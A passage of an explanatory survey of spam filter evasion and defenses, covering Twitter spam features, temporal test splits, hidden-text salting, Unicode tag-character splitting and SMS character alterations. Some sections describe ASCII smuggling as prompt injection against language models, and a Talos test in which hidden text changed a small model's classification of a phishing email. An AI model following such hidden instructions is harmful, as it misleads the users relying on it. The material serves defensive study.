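Twitter spammers could disguise an account as well as a message. In *Die Free or Live Hard?*, Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2011) collected 485,721 accounts and up to 40 recent tweets from each, 14.4 million in total. They checked the links against Google's list of dangerous sites and with a program that detects malicious pages. In 2,933 accounts, more than 10% of the tweets linked to phishing or malware. The researchers spent several days checking these accounts by hand and confirmed 2,060 as spammers. They acknowledge that this is a minimum, because they did not look for spammers who post other kinds of link.

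Published detectors relied on features that these spammers could manipulate. One was the ratio of accounts a user follows to accounts that follow them, since spammers tend to follow many people who don't follow them back. Spammers could improve the ratio by buying followers, swapping them with other users or creating fake accounts. Eight sellers charged between half a cent and five cents per follower. Spammers also posted ordinary tweets between their links to dilute them, and one account used famous quotations. They used software to reword the same pitch so that their tweets weren't obvious duplicates.

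Yang and colleagues ran three published detectors on their sample. The best missed about 27% of the spammers, and the worst missed about half. The missed spammers had more followers and more tweets than spammers in general, and their follower counts were closer to those of ordinary users. The researchers conclude that many spammers had evolved to evade detection.

The market in followers and the reworded tweets are good evidence that some spammers had adapted to evade detectors. The comparison with the missed accounts is much weaker evidence, because a detector that measures followers will miss spammers who have a lot of them, whether or not they acquired those followers to evade detection. The sample is also a snapshot, so it can't show that the same spammers looked different before the detectors existed.

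### Putting a price on a feature

Yang and colleagues wanted features that would be difficult or expensive to fake. They define the robustness of a feature *F* as

$$R(F)=C(F)-P(F)$$

where *C(F)* is what it costs a spammer to evade the feature and *P(F)* is the profit from the spamming that evasion makes possible. A feature is robust if faking it costs much more than it earns. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer makes the same comparison before changing a message.

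For the follower ratio, the formula becomes

$$R=\frac{N}{T}\,c-N\,p$$

Here *N* is the number of accounts the spammer wants to follow, *T* is the highest ratio of followed accounts to followers the detector allows, *c* is the price of a follower and *p* is the profit from following one account. A spammer who follows 2,000 accounts and must keep the ratio at 1 needs 2,000 followers. At the advertised prices, these would cost about $10 to $98. Yang and colleagues put the cost at $50 and consider it small compared with the profit.

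Disguising the text is even easier. If a detector flags accounts in which more than 10% of tweets contain links, the spammer needs nine harmless tweets for each malicious one, and software can post them automatically. Yang and colleagues rate all six text-based features they examined as easy to evade. Of the 24 features they rate in total, 14 are low in robustness, six are medium and four are high.

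One of the four features is the age of the account, which a spammer cannot change without buying an old account. The other three, all new, depend on whom the account follows. Friends and colleagues often follow one another, but the strangers a spammer follows usually don't. One feature therefore measures how many of the possible links between an account's neighbours exist. Another measures how often the account lies on the shortest path between two others, which happens more when it connects people who have nothing to do with each other. Spammers could imitate a normal user by choosing their targets carefully, but then they would reach fewer people.

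The last of the four divides the number of accounts a user follows by the median number of followers those accounts have. The median is harder for a spammer to inflate than the mean. Suppose a spammer follows 1,000 accounts with 100 followers each, then adds a celebrity with 10 million. The mean rises from 100 to about 10,000, but the median is still 100. To raise the median substantially, about half the accounts the spammer follows would have to be popular, and popular accounts rarely make good victims.

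These ratings are partly a matter of judgement, because Yang and colleagues have market prices for followers but not for most of the other terms in their formulas. They rate the follower ratio as medium, even though they calculate that evading it costs very little. They rate three of their own ten new features as low, including the average number of followers among the accounts a user follows, which a few celebrities can distort.

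A detector that combined the ten new features with eight older ones caught 85% of the spammers, compared with 51% to 73% for the published detectors, and had a lower false positive rate. No detector was known to use the new features, so the spammers in the sample had no reason to fake them. The 85% therefore measures how well the features worked before anyone tried to evade them. Whether they keep working depends on whether the cost estimates are accurate, which the experiment did not test.

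### Training on the past and testing on the future

A researcher with a dated archive can come closer to real use by training a classifier on messages sent before a certain date and testing it on later ones. Many experiments split the messages at random instead, as Naveiro and colleagues did. A random split can put messages from the same campaign in both the training and test sets, and it lets the classifier learn from messages sent after those it is tested on.

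Spam researchers had a stricter procedure early on. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes a test that gives a filter one message at a time, in date order. The filter must classify each message before it receives the correct label, which arrives either immediately or after a delay. The delay makes the test more realistic, because people don't report spam the moment it arrives.

*SEROA* (2026) shows how much the choice of split can matter. It compares three classifiers that identify the type of online service behind encrypted network traffic, using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages across classes. All three scored above 90% with a random split, but roughly 75% when the test data came from a later period than the training data. Ordinary drift could explain the drop, and spam classifiers face evasion as well. *Research Methodologies for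 Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that the two splits test different things, and that only the time-ordered split tests what someone deploying a detector needs to know.

Recent studies of malware show that detectors become less accurate as they age. *AsmRAG* (2026) divides test files from June 2023 to December 2024 into four consecutive periods. The F1 score of an established detector, EMBER, fell steadily from 0.948 in the first period to 0.905 in the last, while the score of a new method that looks for similar program code fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. In *DRIFT* (2026), the false negative rates of three detectors of malware-generated domain names rose sharply as the gap between the training year and the test year widened.

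A classifier's false negatives can increase over time without a matching rise in false positives. *LAMDA* (2025) tests Android malware detectors over many years, and it found that F1 scores declined while the false positive rate stayed low and stable, probably because harmless apps changed less than malicious ones. If spam filters age in the same way, they will mainly let more spam through, so operators who rely on complaints about lost mail will get little warning.

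Results from a single cut-off date can also mislead, because they can depend on where the split happens to fall. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls this "temporal luck". On one collection of Android apps, the detector DREBIN averaged 0.72 across several splits and its rival DeepDrebin averaged 0.70, on a score that summarises performance over time. The standard deviations across splits were 0.06 and 0.10 respectively, so a researcher who tried only one date could easily have ranked the two in the opposite order.

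Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained a separate filter on the spam of each year from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on the other years. The filter from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly on spam sent after 2001. The filters from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate on nearly every year, which seems to suggest that spam had stopped changing much. The first filter's decline may be partly because it had much less spam to train on.

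The legitimate mail makes the later results hard to trust. Bhuthegowda used the same Enron emails for every year, so the filters could do well by separating office mail of around 2001 from anything newer. In a filter trained on all the years, character encodings were among the strongest signs of spam, and "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of legitimate mail. Bhuthegowda recognises that both patterns may come from the Enron collection. A filter that depends on them could block a lot of legitimate mail today, and this test would not reveal it. The organisers of the TREC evaluation had tried to prevent such shortcuts by altering the spam to match the recipients, servers and dates of the legitimate mail, according to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007).

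Even a well-matched archive in date order does not show how spammers would respond to the filter being tested. Spammers wrote the later messages to get past the filters in use at the time. A new filter that relies on different features may therefore do better on the archive than it would after a year of protecting real inboxes.

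## Text that the filter reads and the recipient does not see

Much commercial email arrives as HTML source, which the recipient's mail program displays as a formatted page. Many filters score the source, which can contain invisible characters and paragraphs hidden by the styling. Spammers can use this hidden text to evade a filter without weakening their pitch. For example, if they split an incriminating word with an invisible character, the filter may miss the word, but the recipient still reads it as usual.

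### An invisible character inside "funding"

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a very large phishing campaign that hid characters inside words. The emails offered business loans and lines of credit. The senders split words such as "funding" with a tag space, a Unicode character that most fonts and mail programs don't draw. The recipient saw "funding", but the source contained "fun", the tag space and "ding".

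The tag space belongs to a block of 128 codes that includes invisible copies of the ordinary keyboard characters. Unicode's designers meant the block to mark a text's language, a use that is now largely obsolete. AI security researchers found that a person can't see a sentence written in tag characters, but a language model that receives the raw text can decode it and may follow it as an instruction. They call this ASCII smuggling, after the basic character set that the block copies. It is a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI system will process.

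Kochavi and Wolstencroft work for Microsoft, whose researchers found the campaign while looking for prompt injection in email. In the messages they examined, the senders used the tag space only as a separator and included no hidden instructions.

Suppose "funding" is the 20:1 word in the running example. A filter that looks for the exact word finds "fun" and "ding" instead. If it treats both fragments as neutral, the odds of spam fall from 100:1 to 5:1 and the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.83, which is below the 0.9 threshold, so the filter delivers the message.

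The tag space can also disrupt a classifier based on a language model, which splits text into tokens instead of looking up whole words. A common word like "funding" may be a single token that appeared often in the model's training data. With the tag space inside, it may become "fun", one or more rare tokens for the invisible character, and "ding". The model then has to recognise a loan offer from pieces that rarely occurred together in its training data. Kochavi and Wolstencroft think this was the greater benefit to the attacker, but they describe it as a risk and did not measure how often it changes a verdict.

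Spammers have long split words with zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and HTML comments, and many filters remove these before scoring. Those filters may still miss Unicode tag characters, because they are less familiar.

### What Microsoft's counts show

The researchers wrote a signature, a rule that detects any email containing characters from the tag block. The first version kept matching harmless emails with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales. Unicode builds each of these emojis from a plain flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell a region code, such as "gbwls" for Wales. Once the rule excluded the three emojis, most remaining matches came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers who were forwarding or testing emails containing tag characters.

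The signature matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. About 96% of the flagged messages came from senders with finance-themed domain names. The researchers counted 148 of these domains on 9 February, and the twenty busiest all had names built from a set of 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian".

Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February. Microsoft also gives a peak of over 2.3 million on 11 February, but that date comes from a chart that ends a week after the campaign began. The two dates are therefore compatible, although TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* treats them as a contradiction. The senders worked on weekdays and almost stopped at weekends, which suggests scheduled bulk mailing. By late March, weekday volume had fallen by about 80%. Heavy use of the tag space ended after 15 May,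 about three months after it began, though smaller numbers of messages continued into June.

Microsoft reports that other layers of its filter, which did not depend on the tag characters, flagged over 99% of the messages. These layers checked the reputation of the sender, the links and the sending machine, and included classifiers trained on spam and phishing. TNW concludes that the evasion failed. That is a fair description of what happened at Microsoft, although 1% of the messages on the busiest day would have been almost 24,000.

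The figure doesn't show how much the tag space helped the sender. Measuring that would require sending the same messages with and without the tag space and comparing the verdicts. The figure also doesn't cover other mail providers, and a small company that relies on keyword rules could have let far more of these messages through.

One company, the legitimate marketing platform ActiveCampaign, told Microsoft that its own checks gave the same verdicts to messages with and without the invisible characters. But the senders still relayed millions of messages through the platform, so the result offers limited reassurance. ActiveCampaign's good reputation also made the mail harder to block. About 92% of it came from a single range of internet addresses, which legitimate newsletters also used.

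The wider campaign began before the senders adopted the tag space and continued after they dropped it. According to TNW, the security company Fortra had described the campaign in September 2025, when it was using AI-generated emails to target applicants for US Small Business Administration loans. Microsoft does not explain why the senders gave up the tag space. They may have noticed that it didn't help, or changed their mailing software for some other reason.

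### How the trick gave its users away

Tag characters are strong evidence of spam because they are so rare in ordinary mail. Suppose that, apart from their use in the three flags, they appear in one spam message in a thousand and one legitimate message in a million. A filter that checks for them would then multiply the odds of spam by 1,000 when it finds them. In the example, splitting the word lowered the odds to 5:1, but the tag space used to split it raises them to 5,000:1.

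Padding a message with good words carries much less of this risk, because a filter that penalises those words also starts to block real messages. Penalising tag characters outside flag emojis will affect hardly anyone except security researchers. But the penalty works only while spammers keep using those characters. Kochavi and Wolstencroft warn that a signature may stop matching a campaign when its senders change their methods, as happened here in May.

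### Whole paragraphs that nobody sees

A spammer can also leave the suspicious words intact and hide harmless text around them. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, calls this "hidden text salting" and monitored it from 1 March 2024 to 31 July 2025. It uses the term for any irrelevant content that senders hide with styling, including random characters inside a word.

Hiding innocent words in an email is a good word attack without its main drawback. Such an attack can require hundreds of unrelated words, and few people would take a loan offer seriously if they saw all those words with it, but the recipient of a salted email sees only the offer.

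Talos found hidden text most often in the body of the email. It also appeared in attachments and, less often, in the header and the preheader, the preview line that many mail programs show beside the subject. One phishing email impersonating the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield had a preheader about soup recipes. In HTML attachments, senders put meaningless comments between pieces of code to make it harder for a scanner to reconstruct a malicious link.

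The senders hid all this with Cascading Style Sheets (CSS), the standard language for setting the appearance of web pages and HTML emails. Talos groups the methods into three kinds:

- **Text settings** make the letters extremely small or the same colour as the background. A scam posing as PayPal hid "Great news, we've got your order" in letters one pixel high.
- **Visibility settings** make the text fully transparent or tell the mail program not to display it.
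- **Size settings** put the text in a box with no width or height and cut off whatever does not fit.

Hidden text can cause errors in a filter's language detection as well as in its spam score. A phishing email that imitated the retailer Harbor Freight had visible text in English and hidden words in French, which caused Microsoft's language detection to misidentify the email's language. If a filter chooses its rules by the detected language, it may then check an English message with rules for French.

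Barracuda, another security company, reported in July 2026 that it had detected more than a million salted phishing attacks since April. The emails promised gift cards or warned that reward points were about to expire, and the hidden text consisted of stories, casual conversation and project notes. The senders hid each passage in several ways at once, so that a security tool that reversed one of them would still not reveal the text. A filter can easily recognise a passage that appears in thousands of emails, but Barracuda says that generative AI lets senders write different filler for every message at almost no cost.

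The million attacks are those that Barracuda's systems detected, so the figure does not show how many messages reached an inbox and would exclude senders who used salting successfully.

### How common hidden text is

Talos searched email from 30 July to 1 September 2025 for CSS settings that can hide text, and found them much more often in spam than in ham. However, marketing emails use the same settings to hide tracking images, and many legitimate emails contain separate layouts for phones and computers and display only the one that fits the screen. Talos counted the settings without checking what they hid, so its search cannot establish its conclusion that senders use hidden irrelevant text very frequently, "if not always", in spam rather than ham.

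Also, the sample consists of messages that customers of Cisco's email filter had reclassified, so it over-represents mail on which the customer and the filter disagreed. Hidden content could be more or less common in spam that the filter caught without correction.

*Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides a count from researchers who do not sell a filter. They examined the source and appearance of 386 phishing emails reported to Signal Spam, a French service, in 2024. They then scored each email with SpamAssassin, which normally flags a message at 5 points, and used regression to estimate how the score differed between emails with and without each technique, holding the other techniques constant.

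| Technique | Share of emails | Estimated difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Message text placed inside an image | 47.0% | −0.6 |
| Content written in Base64, a code for sending data as plain characters | 31.2% | −1.9 |
| Badly formed HTML | 28.8% | +2.2 |
| Harmless plain-text version alongside the HTML | 21.0% | −0.3 (uncertain) |
| Invisible meaningful text | 15.3% | +1.7 (uncertain) |
| Long invisible random strings | 15.1% | +1.9 (uncertain) |
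| HTML tags inside words | 4.2% | +0.2 (uncertain) |
| Look-alike characters | 0.3% | −1.8 (uncertain) |

The differences here are twice the published coefficients, because the regression coded a technique as 1 when present and −1 when absent. "Uncertain" marks results that could easily be due to chance.

The invisible meaningful text included news articles, Wikipedia passages and ordinary business emails. About a third of the messages with hidden meaningful text also contained hidden random strings, so roughly a quarter of all the emails contained at least one of the two. Hidden text is therefore common in phishing, but less common than putting the message inside an image, which leaves a text filter little text to analyse.

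In their regression, Dalmiere and colleagues found no evidence that hidden text helped senders get past SpamAssassin, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule it out. Badly formed HTML was clearly associated with higher spam scores, so an attempt to confuse the filter probably made some messages easier to catch. These results apply to one version of one filter, and the researchers caution that the associations do not prove what caused the scores. The sample also excludes phishing that a filter blocked before anyone could report it.

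### Hidden text and language models

Language models are vulnerable to salting when they receive the entire source of an email, because the hidden sentences are then part of the input. Talos demonstrated this with a phishing email that imitated Microsoft Outlook and asked recipients to keep their current password. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the email's intent as "neutral", but changed this to "positive" after Talos added a short piece of hidden text. In a similar test on the same email, different hidden text changed the model's answer from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting".

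This example shows what can happen, but not how often. Talos wrote the extra text itself, used one email and one small model, and reported the cases in which the answer changed. The labels it asked for are also quite different from a verdict of spam or legitimate, and a filter would normally combine them with other evidence, such as the sender's reputation. A larger model, or the same model told to ignore hidden content, might have given different answers. The demonstration does show that understanding context doesn't protect a model if that context includes sentences the recipient can't see.

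### Normalising characters before scoring

Microsoft, Cisco and Barracuda sell email filters that use the remedies they recommend, and Cisco Talos and Barracuda both end their accounts by promoting a product. All three companies have a commercial reason to emphasise the threat, and outsiders can't check counts that come from their customers' mail. The remedies are easier to judge, because other researchers have described or tested most of them.

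The simplest defence is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before the filter scores it. Microsoft's rule is to "normalize before you match". If the filter deletes the tag space, "fun" and "ding" become "funding" again, and the odds in the example return to 100:1. Before deleting the character, the filter needs to record that it was present, or it loses strong evidence. The filter can normalise a copy of the message, so that legitimate tag characters, such as those in the Welsh flag emoji, still reach the recipient.

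Normalisation also protects AI assistants that read email, because it removes instructions written in tag characters. But it removes only characters on the filter's list, so Microsoft advises operators to check that their systems handle the tag block as well as the more familiar zero-width spaces.

Homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different codes, are harder to normalise. A filter can't delete a Cyrillic "o" from a word without leaving a gap, so it has to work out which Latin letter it replaced. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), a paper on disguising writing style, cites earlier researchers who found no tool that could convert every homoglyph and had to correct some text by hand. However, only one of the 386 emails in Dalmiere and colleagues' sample used homoglyphs.

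Normalisation does nothing about hidden paragraphs, which consist of ordinary words in ordinary characters.

### Google's character-level defence

A filter can also learn to tolerate altered words, so it doesn't need a rule for every trick. Google built RETVec for this purpose. It is a component that converts words into the numbers a neural network processes. Many classifiers make this conversion using a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, so a single strange character can produce an unfamiliar sequence. RETVec works directly from the characters, without a vocabulary.

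*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each one's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, which gives 384 ones and zeros. A small neural network compresses these into 256 numbers. The researchers trained this network on words from 157 languages, making 20 copies of each word and adding typing errors to 16 of them. The network learned to give versions of the same word similar numbers and different words dissimilar ones. A classifier that uses RETVec can therefore treat a misspelled word much like the original.

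To test this, they trained the same small classifier to sort news articles by topic, using RETVec in one version and a standard tool called SentencePiece in another. Three attack programs then altered characters in articles that the classifiers had sorted correctly. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time against SentencePiece and 44.8% of the time against RETVec. Even so, the RETVec version sorted only about half of all the articles correctly under attack. It was weakest against deleted characters.

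Google's *improving text classification* (2023) reports that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, cut its false positive rate by 19.4% and reduced the use of TPUs, Google's AI chips, by 83%. Bursztein and colleagues explain that, in their test, the new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one would have missed. With the false positive rate held at 0.80%, the share of all spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points. These figures imply that the old version missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%.

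At Gmail's scale, this is still a large number of messages. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* gives a smaller improvement than the 38%, a fall of nearly 18% in false negatives. The two figures may come from different tests. The published results also don't separate messages with altered characters from other spam. Some of the gain may have come from RETVec's better handling of many languages, which also showed in tests without any attack.

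Google has since archived the public version and stopped maintaining it, according to a 2025 notice reproduced on the *RETVec* page of ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The notice doesn't show whether Gmail still uses its own version. In December 2024, Google credited a newer defence, a large language model that reviews user-reported spam, with blocking 20% more spam than before.

### Removing hidden text

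For salted paragraphs, Talos recommends removing hidden text before the rest of the filter processes the message. A program reads the styling and discards anything the recipient would not see. If this works, the innocent words no longer affect the score and never reach a language model.

Hidden text is difficult to detect because there are so many ways to hide it. *PhantomLint* (2025), which concerns hidden instructions to language models in documents, argues that a detector should not depend on any particular method of hiding text. For example, a sender can cover text with an image. The text still has a normal size and colour, so a program that checks only those settings will not remove it. The senders Barracuda described combined several methods in each message, counting on tools that deal with one method at a time.

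Removing too much text can also cause errors. A preheader may be invisible in the open email but appear in the inbox list, where it helps persuade the recipient to open the message. A filter that discards it as hidden loses text that the recipient sees. Emails with separate layouts for phones and computers pose a similar problem, because which text counts as hidden can depend on the screen the filter imitates.

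*VBSF* (Hossary and Tomasin, 2025) describes an earlier method that avoids some of these problems. In 2010, Moens and colleagues analysed the commands that a program issues to draw a message on the screen. They used the colours, sizes and positions in those commands to work out which text would be invisible, and reconstructed the visible text in reading order. Because the method uses the drawing commands, it can detect when one object covers another, which is hard to spot from the text's own styling.

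### Comparing the source with the visible message

A filter that has both the full text and the visible text can use the difference as evidence. Barracuda recommends tools that look for these mismatches, and gives the example of a 20-word message with a link inside a 400-word hidden story. Just removing the story would stop it from lowering the spam score, but would also discard a strong sign that the sender was trying to deceive the filter.

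A legitimate email with two layouts hides a second copy of much the same content, whereas a salted email hides text about something else. A filter that measures only the amount of hidden text could penalise both. One that checks whether the hidden text repeats the visible message has a better chance of telling them apart, though neither Talos nor Barracuda reports testing this.

The same approach can expose a related trick, in which an email's plain-text and HTML versions differ. The plain-text version is for programs that don't display HTML, and it is supposed to match the HTML version. In 21% of the phishing emails that Dalmiere and colleagues examined, the plain-text version contained harmless or unrelated content, while the HTML version contained the scam. A filter that saves time by reading only the plain text would score a message that most recipients never see.

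### Reading a picture of the message

The most thorough defence is to display the email as the recipient's program would, take a picture and read the text in it with optical character recognition (OCR). The extracted text leaves out the tag space, which no font draws, and any paragraph successfully hidden from the recipient. OCR will usually read a Cyrillic "o" as the intended Latin letter because the two look alike. It can also recover the text of messages sent as an image, which was the most common technique in Dalmiere and colleagues' sample. Microsoft says its filter can do this.

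Hossary and Tomasin trained six kinds of classifier on the HTML source of emails, and again on text that OCR extracted from pictures of the same emails. They used 4,009 legitimate and 3,800 spam emails, most from the Enron and SpamAssassin collections. With the OCR text, accuracy rose from 94% to 96% for naive Bayes and from 80% to 96% for a support vector machine, but one of the six classifiers did not improve. Their full system combined two text classifiers with a neural network that classified the picture itself, and it was 98.3% accurate.

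These results provide little evidence about hidden text, because the researchers added tricks such as HTML comments and injected words to only a few of the messages and did not report the accuracy on those separately. Most of the improvement probably came from removing ordinary HTML code, which can clutter a classifier's training text.

The false positive rate is also higher than it first appears. Hossary and Tomasin report 1.2% false positives and 0.5% false negatives. These add up to the system's total error rate of 1.7%, so both seem to be percentages of all the test mail. If the test mail had the same proportion of spam as the whole collection, the system wrongly flagged about 2.3% of legitimate messages, which is too many for most people's inboxes.

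Displaying every message and reading it with OCR also takes far more computing power than scanning its source. Dalmiere and colleagues note this, and add that poor image quality, complex backgrounds or deliberately distorted letters can cause OCR errors. None of the phishing emails in their sample used distorted text, perhaps because senders rarely needed it to get past filters. A provider could reduce the computation by using OCR only on messages that contain hidden text, invisible characters or very little text outside images.

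*When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) showed that small accents and other marks around letters can also make OCR misread words that people still understand. A detector of abusive comments that received its text through OCR classified 87.6% of comments correctly before the attack and 31.8% after up to five marks were added to each. In a survey of 200 people, large majorities still judged the altered comments correctly. Unlike a tag space, the marks are visible, so stray accents in an email from a bank or shop look suspicious to a careful reader.

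## Phone spam filters tested against altered messages

A text message is short and has no HTML styling that could hide a paragraph, so a spammer has to change the words themselves to get past a filter. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, measured how well such changes work against three messaging apps, three online services and eleven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

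A text message may pass through several filters. The mobile operator's firewall checks its origin and looks for bulk sending, some operators also scan the wording, and an app on the phone may classify the message on arrival. To test only how filters respond to wording, Salman and colleagues sent messages to the apps from a new SIM card, so its number had no existing reputation, and submitted text directly to the online services. The results therefore don't measure the protection operators provide by blocking suspicious senders.

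### The messages and the alterations

The messages date from 2012 to 2024 and come from several public datasets, Twitter, and scam-reporting services in Australia and Britain. Salman and colleagues give the total as 67,010, but their counts of 40,837 legitimate and 26,181 spam messages add up to 67,018. They randomly chose 5,000 of each as a test set and kept the rest for training. They say they drew 300 messages from the test spam to alter, but many of their percentages, such as 65.8%, are impossible with 300 messages and would be consistent with 392.

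They altered these messages in nine ways:

- Five alterations visibly change characters: adding a space inside a word, deleting a letter, inserting one, swapping two neighbouring letters, and replacing a letter with a similar keyboard character, such as "0" for "o".
- One replaces a word with another that appears in similar contexts.
- Three work at the level of character codes: adding invisible characters, substituting homoglyphs, and adding control characters that make the phone display stored text in a different order.

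For the visible changes, the software altered only words on a list of the 500 most frequent spam keywords, and changed at most one character in each. It left links, email addresses and phone numbers unchanged. These limits should keep the messages readable, but Salman and colleagues did not test this with readers.

Altering character codes is no use to a spammer if the phone or the network undoes the change. Salman and colleagues tested this by sending ten messages with each kind of character-code alteration to an Android phone and an iPhone, both by ordinary SMS and by RCS, its internet-based successor. The invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact, and the messages looked normal on both phones. The reordering trick failed because the sender's messaging app corrupted the control character as the message was being composed. The researchers therefore do not count it as a real threat,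 though they still report its effect on classifiers. They used one SIM card in one country, and another operator might convert unusual characters in transit.

### Results on unaltered messages

None of the filters met the researchers' benchmark of missing less than 5% of spam, even when the messages were unaltered. The table shows all the apps and services and some of the open models, using Salman and colleagues' short names.

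| Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mezo (Android app) | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| VeroSMS (iPhone app) | 23.7% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield (iPhone app) | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Plino (online service) | 16.6% | 65.0% |
| OOPSpam (online service) | 68.8% | 0.5% |
| SpamHunter (online service) | 85.4% | 7.9% |
| satish860_sms (best open model) | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| maria_distilbert (open model) | 11.2% | 0.5% |
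| maria_roberta (open model) | 31.8% | 0.3% |
| leeboykt (least accurate open model) | 73.3% | 6.3% |

Mezo missed slightly less spam than the best open model but wrongly flagged about six times as many legitimate messages. The online services did badly partly because their makers designed them for email or general text. Salman and colleagues found no service built specifically for text messages.

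Salman and colleagues downloaded 33 open models from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and got 11 to work. They don't know what data the models were trained on, so some may have been trained on some of the test messages, which would inflate their results. Most of the models rarely flagged legitimate messages but missed a lot of spam, perhaps because they were trained on older examples. In a sample of 200 spam messages that the open models missed by majority vote, more than half were promotions. Toth and colleagues had found the same weakness in language models that classified email.

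### Losses under each alteration

Salman and colleagues then tested the apps and the seven most accurate open models on the altered spam. They report no such results for the online services. The table shows the share of spam that six of the filters detected.

| Alteration | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS | satish860_sms | maria_roberta | mrm8488_bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 78.5% | 79.3% | 96.4% | 99.7% | 78.3% |
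| Space added | 47.3% | 51.4% | 54.8% | 51.0% | 58.7% | 81.1% |
| Letter inserted | 62.7% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Letter deleted | 59.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 80.6% |
| Letters swapped | 64.7% | 63.2% | 69.7% | 70.2% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| Similar keyboard character | 66.2% | 69.8% | 70.4% | 66.8% | 72.7% | 87.2% |
| Word replaced | 72.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
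| Invisible character | 42.6% | 45.2% | 46.3% | 88.3% | 17.6% | 55.6% |
| Homoglyph | 41.2% | 42.7% | 40.4% | 36.0% | 17.6% | 70.9% |

Mezo, the best app, missed about a tenth of this spam before the alterations and more than half once words contained a stray space, an invisible character or a homoglyph. Replacing words reduced the apps' detection much less than splitting words did.

The open models varied more. Invisible characters barely affected satish860_sms but defeated maria_roberta almost completely. The model mrm8488_bert detected more spam after every visible alteration, which suggests it treated odd spelling as a sign of spam.

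The figures are comparable only within a column, because some of the detection rates before alteration are hard to explain. On the full test set, maria_roberta detected 68.2% of spam, but it detected 99.7% of the messages chosen for alteration before they were changed. A random sample of 300 would almost never differ by that much. The chosen messages may have been unusually easy for this model to detect. If so, the drop to 17.6% shows how much alteration can reduce detection of easy spam, but is weaker evidence about spam in general.

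Salman and colleagues told the developers of the apps and services about the results six months before publication and received no reply.

### Training on altered messages

Salman and colleagues also trained seven classifiers on the 57,018 messages outside the test set. The best was a small version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. It missed 1.1% of the test spam and wrongly flagged 0.3% of legitimate messages. It also missed three of the 913 scam texts in a separate collection published in 2024. That collection contains no legitimate messages, so it can't be used to check whether false positives had increased.

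The support vector machine, which works from a list of known words, detected 76.8% of the selected messages before alteration but only 10.5% to 18.1% afterwards, depending on the alteration. BERT, which can also use word fragments and context, still detected at least 94% of messages with visible alterations or invisible characters, but only 41.3% of those with homoglyphs.

Salman and colleagues used adversarial training to strengthen BERT. They altered copies of a tenth of the training spam, about 2,100 messages, using all nine methods. They then added the copies to the training data, labelled as spam, and retrained the model. In a second experiment, they made copies with only two of the methods (inserting letters and adding invisible characters) to test whether this would also protect BERT against the other seven.

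| Alteration | BERT, ordinary training | BERT, trained on all nine | BERT, trained on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space added | 94.1% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Letter inserted | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% (seen) |
| Letter deleted | 95.2% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Similar keyboard character | 96.4% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Word replaced | 97.2% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Invisible character | 94.9% | 94.6% | 98.7% (seen) |
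| Homoglyph | 41.3% | 99.5% | 79.7% |
| Reordering | 86.5% | 98.2% | 94.2% |

BERT trained on two alterations handled other visible ones almost as well as BERT trained on all nine, but it scored nearly 20 points lower on homoglyphs. Salman and colleagues conclude that the protection carries over to similar alterations but drops sharply for different ones. They attribute the gap to the homoglyphs' change of script, because the visible alterations only rearrange or replace characters found on an ordinary keyboard.

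The practical warning is sound, because a filter that misses a fifth of homoglyph spam gives spammers an obvious method. But the contrast between families is less clear than it looks. Ordinary BERT already detected at least 94% of the visibly altered spam, so it had little room to improve. Adding training examples that contained no homoglyphs still raised homoglyph detection by 38 points, about two-thirds of the gain from full training. For added spaces, which belong to the supposedly easy family, the proportion was only half.

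Full training also raised the share of legitimate messages that BERT wrongly flagged from 0.30% to 0.82%, or from about 15 to 41 of the 5,000 in the test set. Salman and colleagues call this increase marginal, but it nearly triples the number of legitimate messages flagged as spam.

### Did test messages leak into training?

The paper is inconsistent about where the altered training messages came from. In describing their method, Salman and colleagues say they sampled a tenth of the spam in the test set, but in their accounts of both experiments they say they used the training set. In the second account, they add that they took none of the 300 messages reserved for alteration.

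If they did use the test set, they trained BERT on altered copies of 500 of the 5,000 spam messages they later tested it on, probably including about 30 of the 300. This could inflate the scores by up to about ten points, since the other nine-tenths of the messages would still be new to the model, but it could not explain the rise from 41.3% to 99.5% on homoglyphs.

The random split between training and test messages may have inflated the results more, because BERT may have trained on altered versions of messages nearly identical to those in the test set.

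The test also resembles the training because the same software altered words from the same list of 500 in both, a limitation shared with Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment. Salman and colleagues tested the retrained BERT on altered messages they had already prepared, but a real spammer could send the retrained filter new variants until one got through.

### Three ways to combine detectors

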